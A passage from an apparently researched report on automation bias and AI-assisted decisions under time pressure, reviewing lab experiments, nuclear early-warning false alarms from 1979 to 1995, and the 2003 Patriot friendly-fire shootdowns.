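Rushed people often use a machine more, as they did in the missile planning experiment by Boussemart and colleagues. How much they should use it depends on how well they do alone, and they do much worse alone when rushed. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) had members of the public prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by following logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent. Some people saw its recommendation and explanation at the start, and others saw them only after giving their own answer.

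In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. For half, a clock counted down 60 seconds for each patient and turned red at zero, though they could still answer after that. The scores in this table give half credit for a second-best medicine, and "bad advice" includes both second-best and wrong recommendations.

| Help | Clock | Score | Seconds per patient | Bad advice followed |
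|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| None | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| Advice first | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Showing people the advice first raised their scores by 11 points without time pressure and by 23 points with it. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first. They also followed more bad advice, but their scores were not significantly lower. Showing advice first therefore looks like a good choice for a doctor with many minor cases waiting. When a single wrong recommendation could start a war, how often people follow bad advice matters more than their average score.

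In an earlier experiment, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off every five minutes for the same 159 people. Participants were not significantly more likely to follow bad advice when the advice came first. One likely reason is that they kept up the same fast pace after the timer disappeared, so the periods without it were not a fair comparison. If trained crews react the same way, habits learned in fast drills could carry over into situations that allow more time.

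Whether people see the AI's output before or after making their own decision can reverse the effect of time on reliance. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) gave people the AI's prediction at the start, and people with more time were more likely to move away from it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues (2023) asked for a decision first and then gave the AI's recommendation, and people with more time were more likely to accept it. In both studies, people short of time stuck with whatever came first, which was the AI's prediction in one and their own decision in the other. A rushed crew that sees the advice first is therefore likely to agree with it, while advice shown after the crew has decided may come too late to correct a mistake.

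Time pressure can also make people less accurate when they have enough time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked about 300 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice, which was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. They took about 30 seconds when untimed, but when they had to be right within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, they took only about 20 and were less accurate. One participant admitted to simply going along with the AI in the timed rounds. The experiment shows that rushing makes people use advice less well, but it had no group with evidence alone, so it doesn't show whether a different display would have helped.

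### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments tested different people, using different machines, under different kinds of pressure, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

| Experiment | People | Deadline | Aid was right | Group with evidence only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing, in Bragg and colleagues | 27 commercial pilots | The approaching stall | 70% | Yes |
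| Skitka | 80 students | 10 seconds for a gauge | 94% | No |
| Adam and colleagues | 438 clinicians, 516 others | None reported | No score | Yes |
| Swaroop and colleagues, larger experiment | 316 members of the public | 60-second clock, for half of them | 60%, and second-best in a further 20% | No |
| Haduong and Smith | About 300 members of the public | 30 seconds, in some rounds | 50% | No |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | 34 clinicians | 30 seconds after each case | 75% | Yes, but without the risk estimate |
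| Benk and Miller | 290 members of the public | None reported | 70% | Yes |

Reliability explains part of it. An aid that is right 70 or 75 percent of the time is close to the point where people would do better to ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a review of earlier experiments, puts that point at roughly 75 percent and notes that people may keep depending on an aid that falls below it. The figure must vary with the task, since the icing aid needed about 83 percent to break even. Better AI will make fewer mistakes, which favours recommendations on average. But Rovira and colleagues' result suggests that each remaining mistake may then do more damage, because people have stopped checking for mistakes. Commanders should give more weight to the drop in mistakes if they care about average results, and to the damage from each one if they fear a single catastrophe.

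Expertise gave only limited protection against bad advice. The pilots were professionals, and wrong information still led them to stall 89 percent of the time. The clinicians in the crisis line experiment followed a biased recommendation almost as readily as non-experts did. The trauma clinicians mostly kept to their own judgment, probably because they knew more independently of the machine. They had heard the whole case and had often made up their minds before the advice came. A pilot cannot see ice on the tailplane. In a survey by Bragg and colleagues, 93 percent of 386 pilots said that looking for ice was their main way of detecting it, so most pilots have no familiar way to check an aid's report of tail ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice causes, but that was evidently not enough for the pilots to catch the error. If this explanation is right, a radar officer who sees only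 what the software has already processed is more like the pilots than the trauma clinicians.

The studies also differed in when the advice arrived. The trauma clinicians received theirs last, which protected them from wrong recommendations but also meant that a third of the correct ones came too late. The computer could have given its advice earlier only by using fewer findings, which would have made the advice less accurate. Every system that monitors an event in progress has this tradeoff between speed and accuracy, whereas one that reads a finished X-ray can have its recommendation ready before the doctor looks at the image.

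Averages also hide large differences between people. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from people's behaviour in the first half of a session who would follow bad advice in the second half. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 295 people judged whether faces were real or AI-made, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with a more favourable view of AI were worse at telling the faces apart. Trust in other people made no such difference among those who believed the guidance came from humans. The same display could therefore suit an officer who is sceptical of AI but mislead one who is enthusiastic about it.

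"Evidence" and "recommendation" also meant different things in different experiments. The evidence was a location on a diagram for the pilots, a list of findings for the trauma clinicians, a single flag on the crisis line and a set of tools for the puzzle solvers. Only the puzzle solvers' tools showed how certain the machine was. None of these experiments used experts on a deadline to compare the display described at the start of this report, a plain estimate with its probability, with the same estimate plus a recommended action.

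The missing experiment would also need real stakes. Haduong and Smith tried to create some by taking 80 cents from participants for every wrong answer. People then spent 40 percent longer on their first judgement and 10 percent longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. In other rounds, time pressure sped people up. A missile crew would face the threat of loss and time pressure at once, but these experiments tested them only separately, on people judging hotel reviews.

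## Nuclear early warning, where assessing an attack is kept apart from advising a response

Faulty equipment has more than once made people believe that nuclear missiles were on their way, which no experiment can do. Declassified memos and congressional reports describe the American cases in detail, including the numbers on each screen and how soon somebody acted on them.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives the fullest public description of the warning procedure. It also followed false alarms, in which computers twice reported a Soviet attack that June. The equipment and some of the military commands have changed since then, and current procedures are mostly secret.

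### From a rocket's heat to a conference call

Satellites detect an attack first, when their infrared sensors pick up the heat of a burning rocket motor. Software compares this heat with that of past missile launches, and ground radars then look for the missile itself. Sunlight reflected from a cloud can resemble hot exhaust, but it should not produce a radar track. The military calls this use of two kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology". It gives officers an independent second signal, which they could not get by looking at the same data again.

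The data go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado. In 1980 NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, a backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars also sent their data directly to all four posts. Officers outside NORAD therefore had two reports of a submarine attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers.

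If the data look threatening or ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts hold a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander thinks the threat could be real, more senior officers join a "threat assessment conference" and can order steps to protect bombers and command posts. A "missile attack conference" includes the president.

Almost every alarm ends at the display conference. Between January 1979 and June 1980 officers held 3,703 routine ones, about seven a day, to deal with harmless events or changes to the sensors. They held another 147 about possible threats to North America. In the same period they held four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

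Unless marked otherwise, the times in the table below are for an intercontinental missile that flies for about thirty minutes. The steps overlap. The satellite and radar warning times come from *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection from the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents. The radar figures date from the 1960s.

| Step | Who or what does it | Result | Time |
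|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared detection | Satellites and software | A launch and its rough direction | 25 to 30 minutes before impact |
| Radar detection | Radars and software | A track and a likely target | About 15 minutes before impact, or 3 to 7 for a missile from a submarine near the coast |
| Assessment | NORAD's crew and commander | A judgement of whether an attack is under way, with a level of confidence | About 3 minutes |
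| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers | An agreed view of the threat, and protective steps | No published limit; under 6 minutes in November 1979 |
| Missile attack conference | The president and advisers | A choice of response | 10 to 12 minutes at most |

On these figures, radar would confirm an intercontinental missile 10 to 15 minutes after a satellite had reported it. A crew with three minutes to give its judgement would have to do so before then. Radar is therefore most useful for catching false reports of submarine missiles, because real ones should appear on radar within minutes of launch. For missiles reported from deep inside Russia, radar helps only if somebody is willing to wait for its confirmation.

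NORAD's stated level of confidence can also mislead. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called William Odom, a White House military aide, about a submarine-launched missile that one West Coast radar had reported with high confidence. Odom told his superior the same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that NORAD kept repeating "we have high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The radar was working and had detected a real object, but the object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit, and confidence in the radar did not make an attack likely.

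The wording mattered because, under the procedures of the time, an assessment of medium or high confidence was supposed to move the call directly to a missile attack conference. Odom thought the officer running the October call should, technically, have brought in the defense secretary and the national security adviser. The officer considered doing so but held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

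### Where people start to recommend

Nuclear response options enter the sequence only when the president joins the call and the officer running it from the Pentagon reads them out. President Carter rehearsed this on 6 October 1977, in a simulated attack that the National Security Archive (2024) reconstructed from declassified records. The officer read from a "Decision Handbook", a copy of which travels with the president. It listed three responses to a surprise attack, at least two of which probably involved hundreds of warheads or more.

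In the terms used earlier, that is a list of options, read aloud by a person. Recommendations come from the president's advisers, and in 1977 this part went badly. More than twenty people were on the line, and Carter's deputy national security adviser remembered him asking how he could take advice from people he didn't know. Carter also found the handbook too complicated and wanted a shorter checklist. It had been written without any indication from a president of what he would want to see. A president with ten minutes can hardly invent a fourth response, so the planners who chose the three had already made part of the recommendation.

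Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep warning and response under separate commanders. They had asked officials whether SAC, which would have carried out much of a nuclear response, should also judge whether an attack was real. None of them thought it should, because both jobs would have to be done at a moment of extreme tension and call for different kinds of judgement. But the senators admitted that almost nobody had formally studied the question, and they asked for research to test the intuitive answer. The experiments described in the previous section don't settle the question, because none of them divided the two jobs between different people.

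Even in 1980, assessing an attack was not fully separate from advising a response. SAC's duty officer had orders to send bomber crews to their aircraft on any indication of an attack, so a number on a screen worked as a directive even though it named no action. The rule was reasonable because bombers need the few minutes of warning to escape, and crews who have started their engines can switch them off again.

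### Two attacks that existed only on screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed an all-out Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes an unmistakable pattern of missiles aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It was convincing because a test simulation of just such an attack had entered the live warning system. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and that a person, a computer or both might have caused it (Hartinger, 1980). Most retellings attribute it to a training tape that somebody loaded by mistake.

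A direct line to the sensors exposed the error. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, according to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown that Odom (1979) forwarded for the president in *NORAD False Alarm*. The radars were also working, and they showed none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display. The officers on the conference call judged the attack false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment. By the end of the episode, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, without the president aboard.

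A more dramatic version comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary. Odom wakes Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then calls again to report 2,200. Brzezinski is a minute from telephoning the president when a third call cancels the alarm. This version is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo, in which the doubts began within a minute. Odom also followed night-time calls about other false alarms, in October 1979 and June 1980, so the story may combine several incidents.

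The screens were less convincing on 3 June 1980. SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, gives the rest of the sequence:

- In less than two minutes, with the count at 200, SAC told its bomber crews to start their engines.
- After six minutes, SAC's display added 2,020 missiles, supposedly from the long-range radars.
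- After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.
- After 32 minutes, officers closed the threat assessment conference, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

NORAD's own screen never showed an attack. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was turning some of the zeros into twos.

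Officers suspected an error from the start. The numbers made no sense as an attack and differed between command posts, and the sensor readings on the same boards stayed blank. Even so, ending the alert took about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was responding to the conference itself. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers so busy tracing stray data could have dealt with a real attack if one had followed. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead somebody to ignore a real one.

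NORAD quickly added software to catch the fault, but the software missed it when it returned on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD later changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, and installed a screen that showed its staff what they were sending out. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews, so the display was again treated as evidence rather than as a directive.

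### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

The most famous false alarm is also the least documented, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who described it to journalists years later. On 26 September 1983 he was in charge of the night shift at a satellite warning bunker south of Moscow. By his account, a siren sounded and a screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer reported one American missile, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating.

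Petrov had little other evidence. Staff who checked the satellite's visible-light picture could not see a missile, but the light was poor. Ground radars could not yet have detected one over the horizon. He thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted a new system that the military had rushed into service. He told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction, though he later put the odds that he was right at about even. The radars never detected any missiles, and investigators blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

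Petrov had received a conclusion rather than evidence. His screen showed a missile warning with a reliability rating that did not allow for the possibility that the system had misread the sunlight. But the system did not recommend a response, and his job was only to say whether the warning was real. That may have made it easier to contradict the computer, because he could reject its conclusion without also deciding whether his country would retaliate.

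Petrov's superiors might have judged the same warning differently. Soviet sensors gave 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an American attack, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, and the United States was about to place missiles in Europe that could arrive in eight minutes. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had the "main objective" of not missing preparations for a nuclear strike, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018). Leaders who already feared an attack would have thought one more likely than Petrov did, even before the warning, and people under orders not to miss an attack tend to act on weaker evidence.

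In the Norwegian case, Russian radars correctly detected a large rocket, which scientists had launched from Norway on 25 January 1995 for research, but it looked like the opening of an American attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) recounts that President Boris Yeltsin reported activating Russia's mobile nuclear command system. This alarm therefore reached a higher level than the other three. It ended within minutes, once operators could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. It is unclear how close Yeltsin came to a decision, since much of the public story depends on his own statement.

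A second radar would only have confirmed that there was a rocket. The crew needed to know whose it was and what it was for, and that information was in a letter.

### Did a person save the day?

People made the decisive judgement in all four cases, but in 1979 and 1980 they could do so only because designers had given them a second source to check. An officer with only NORAD's screen in November 1979 would have seen what looked like a real attack. Brown credited both the duplicate warning paths and the officers' good sense. A simple program could have made the same comparison, but software missed the fault on 6 June, which is a reason not to rely on a program alone. Petrov is the better example of human judgement, because he had no working check and reasoned from what he knew about war and his equipment.

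Officials disagreed about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the congressional auditors at GAO, said that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views may be right, since no officer was about to launch a missile but bombers with their engines running could have alarmed Moscow.

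According to a National Security Archive summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since Soviet forces had fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise on 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed. One missile's possible paths seemed to include the United States, which was enough to cause a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed during that exercise, the sensors would have shown real missiles at the same time as the false warning.

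Four safe endings also do not prove that the procedure is safe. If each alarm had carried a one in five chance of ending in a launch, all four would still have ended safely 41 percent of the time. The 147 possible threats that officers discussed in 1979 and early 1980 are a larger sample. None led to a launch, so the risk for each was probably below about 2 percent, but most were far less frightening than these four alarms. At nearly a hundred such calls a year, even a 1 percent risk per call would be intolerable. The sample is also biased, because a nuclear war might have left few people to study the alarm that caused it.

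No machine recommended a launch in these cases, so they cannot show whether officers would have resisted such a recommendation. They do show that advice can be no better than the data behind it. A program that read NORAD's display in November 1979 would have advised preparing for a massive attack, and its advice would have looked like a second opinion while adding no evidence. If it had also read the sensors, it could have advised waiting.

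### Where AI is entering the warning system

AI has seen only limited use in nuclear operations, according to Scharre and Depp. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), they judged that this work was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear projects continued, such as AI for the cybersecurity of command networks.

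The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, expresses more concern about AI's indirect influence. AI that supports intelligence analysis could influence how leaders interpret a warning even if nobody has installed it in the warning system. This is compatible with Scharre and Depp's judgement, since a tool bought for conventional war can still affect what a president hears in a nuclear crisis.

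People still interpret the warnings from today's partly automated sensors, as Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains. Agahi describes three ways in which AI could help them, and each would have suited some past alarms better than others:

- **Rejecting false tracks.** In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. That might have identified the falling rocket part of October 1979. It would probably not have helped with the Norwegian rocket, which flew much like a missile.
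- **Matching heat signatures.** Software could compare a suspected launch with known missiles, as the American system already did in a simpler form in 1980. A better version might have recognised Petrov's sunlight.
- **Spotting faulty sensors.** AI could look for unusual readings that suggest a malfunction. In June 1980, however, the sensors were fine and the fault lay in the communications equipment, so the software would have to monitor the whole chain.

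The Pentagon is also looking for software that would combine data from all the sensors. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, invited proposals for a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* until 24 September 2026. The software would merge satellite images, radar, video and intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores, and attribute events to particular actors. New data should reach the screen within five seconds, and preferably within two. The description covers space and missile threats in general and does not mention nuclear warning. In *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, Peck (2026) connects such work with the shortage of interceptors, which forces operators to decide quickly where to use them.

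The unit wants the same alerts to serve analysts, people supervising an automated system, and fully automated workflows. An alert with a confidence score is evidence for an analyst, but in an automated workflow it can trigger an action, much as crews went to their bombers because of the count on SAC's screen.

Merging the sensors could also hide disagreements like the ones that let officers catch the errors of 1979 and 1980. A single score might show such a disagreement as a moderate probability of attack. In November 1979, officers needed to know that NORAD's computer showed 1,400 missiles while the satellites and radars showed none. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which would help if the display shows the crew the conflict within their three minutes.

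Some military planners want warning to begin before launch. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from June 2026, argues that AI is entering systems meant to predict a launch, so that the United States could prevent it by sabotage, cyberattack or a strike on the launcher. A second kind of sensor offers much less protection against false alarms before a launch, because satellites would have no exhaust to detect and radars no missile to track. Officers would have to judge a forecast of an enemy's intentions.

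## Patriot, where the system classified the target and proposed the shot

In the nuclear false alarms, software reported an attack and people decided how to respond. The US Army's Patriot air defence system also classifies a target, ranks it as a threat and proposes it to the crew for firing, or fires without waiting for them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units stopped nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. They also shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

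### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, eight launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers sit side by side at their screens. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre, where a tactical director supervises the air battle. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a field manual, describes the equipment and the order in which it works. In outline, a battery in 2003 handled a track like this:

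1. The radar detects an object and starts to track it.
2. The computer classifies the object by comparing its flight profile, such as its speed, height and angle of descent, with stored criteria. One possible label is "anti-radiation missile", a missile that homes in on a radar's own signal.
3. The radar queries the object through identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded exchange that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The computer or the crew then marks the track as friendly, hostile or unknown.
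4. The computer ranks the threatening tracks.
5. The system fires once a soldier approves (semi-automatic mode) or unless a soldier vetoes the shot (automatic mode).

The crew saw the system's classification mainly as a symbol on the radar screen. Riggs (2004) reports in *Blue On Blue* that they had to open a separate page of data to see the object's speed. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with a Patriot battalion and relied partly on unnamed sources. The rules allowed crews to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, so the symbol for one was in effect a recommendation to fire.

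When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews to leave automatic mode off. Hawley learned from an engineer that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. By 2002, it was the default in the Army's manual (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024).

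### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time, the second of two Tornados returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait had just begun its descent and was a little under 18,000 feet. The Royal Air Force names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A Patriot crew protecting ground troops was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on their screen, coming straight towards them.

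The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, says the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the track through IFF and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired, and their missile instantly killed both men aboard the Tornado. An Australian Army article, The Cove's *Lessons learned*, says three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The two figures need not conflict, since the longer one includes the interceptor's flight.

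The board found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. A Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF transponder had probably lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributing factor, although the codes would have been useless if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

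The crew also had no data link to battalion headquarters, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only by radio, relayed through a neighbouring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, judged that relay too slow for checking the track before the apparent missile arrived. But headquarters could have used it earlier to pass on narrower criteria, which the crew could have typed in by hand.

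If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have survived, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, the crew might have died by waiting. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

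After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any shot. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until somebody readied them.

Ten days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s near Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile, and the battalion command centre designated the track as one. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile heading for its own position. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command's finding that these reports made all three crews "increasingly confident". The crews made the same mistake across three sites as the officer who counts her own reading of the radar as a second signal.

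Riggs's sources said that the front battery's screen showed a launch point in Iraq, a predicted impact on the battery itself and confirmation from other radars. The crew had seen many false missile tracks in the preceding weeks, but none as persuasive as this one.

The tactical director then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. White died before anyone opened the page that showed the target's speed.

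In Central Command's account, by contrast, the command centre ordered the launch. Central Command also concluded that the crews had mistaken the jet for a missile, whereas Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and thinks there was no object behind it. In Hawley's account, the interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so it may be impossible to establish whether the command centre ordered the launch or what the radars detected.

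Officers at another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the second F/A-18's symbol change to that of a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, but they had more time and held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, the display at the battery that had shot White down showed fifteen missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its command centre. Its commanders had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the display and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one had been a real missile, the decision not to fire could also have been deadly.

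### Which causes an evidence display would have changed

An evidence display would have helped with some of the causes of these losses and not with others:

| Cause | What went wrong in 2003 | What an evidence display could change |
|---|---|---|
| Classification rules | A landing Tornado fitted the criteria for a missile, and a false track passed as a ballistic missile | Little, unless it also showed how often the label was wrong |
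| IFF | The Tornado did not reply, and the battery lacked a second set of codes | It could present silence as weak evidence |
| Isolation | One battery had no data link, and the linked crews repeated one another's error | It could show that data were missing, but not supply them |
| Training | Crews practised fast drills and rarely practised doubting a track | Very little by itself |
| Trust in the system | Crews fired on the strength of a symbol | Perhaps a good deal, if they had time to read it |

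The IFF problem shows how such a display could have helped. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises before the war. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer and that enemy missiles never answer. Silence then multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by ten. But the board counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every ballistic missile that Patriot engaged in thirty days of war. If anti-radiation missiles were equally rare, a silent track would still be 400 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile. The flight profile would have to provide very strong evidence of a missile to outweigh those odds, and the broad criteria could not provide it.

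Friendly aircraft also outnumbered missiles by so much that even a good classifier could produce mostly false alarms. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one in a thousand for a missile, it would have reported 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's software, displays and largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

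A useful display for the crew that fired on the Tornado would have shown on the main screen that the Mode 4 reply, Mode 1 codes and data link were missing, which might have been enough to make them wait. But a display that used the same criteria to report a high probability of a missile could have misled them as badly as wrong evidence misled the pilots in the icing experiment.

Accounts differ on whether the radars were tracking White's aircraft. If they were, showing its speed beside the symbol might have saved him. If the track was a ghost, its apparent speed may have looked like a missile's. On Hawley's account, though, the fatal step was that the system fired by default. If it had needed explicit consent, the order to ready the launchers would not have fired anything.

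In 2004 Hawley's team began an Army Research Laboratory review that dealt mainly with training and trust. The general who requested it had asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley gave his answer in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to watch for errors, a job that people do badly. The crews then relied on the machine too readily, a case of automation bias, but the team was careful not to blame them too much because they had done what the Army taught them. After the 1991 war the Army had cut training and used less experienced crews, although Hawley had warned about relying on automation in this way in a 1992 paper.

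### The missiles Patriot stopped

Patriot's main job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and it did that well. Its crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as confirmed successes and the ninth as probable, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Boese reported in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that crews let another six missiles go because of where they were going to land. No soldier could calculate a missile's impact point in time without the system's help.

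The Iraqi missiles were not the hardest test for Patriot. The analyst Victoria Samson, whose criticisms appear in *Patriots hold your applause* (2003), noted that they were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriot could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were relatively slow, but still rated them as somewhat demanding targets because their range was short and crews had to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

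Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. A commander might accept even that rate if the alternative were nine missiles landing among troops. The Army credited the first interception alone with protecting 4,000 soldiers. But the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado under the self-defence rule for anti-radiation missiles, and the criteria for those could have been narrower without preventing a single interception of a ballistic missile. The F/A-18 is a harder case, because the automatic mode that killed White was there to stop ballistic missiles.

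Hawley's case for automation against ballistic missiles is strongest when many arrive together, because they could overwhelm a crew that checked each one. Events after White's death support his case. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck.

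### How the Navy used a similar machine

Aegis, the air defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, has much the same modes as Patriot. Its crew can identify tracks by hand, turn on preset rules that identify them automatically, or let the system fire at threats that meet set conditions unless somebody stops it. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue that the Army and Navy nevertheless taught their crews opposite habits.

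The Army preferred to run Patriot in automatic mode and trained its crews with rote drills. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not answer.

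The same manual made an exception when time was short, requiring the crew to assume that a contact was an enemy if the correct reply did not come. A Navy crew with one minute left might therefore have treated the silent Tornado just as the Patriot crew did. Despite the Navy's habits, the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, and the Gettysburg shot down an American jet in 2024, an accident that Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes. Such accidents have been too rare to show which service's approach is safer.

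### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board asked for a Patriot that gave its operators more control. The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. The setting serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, without the danger that readying them will trigger a shot. In effect, the system goes back to recommending a shot rather than firing unless an operator vetoes it.

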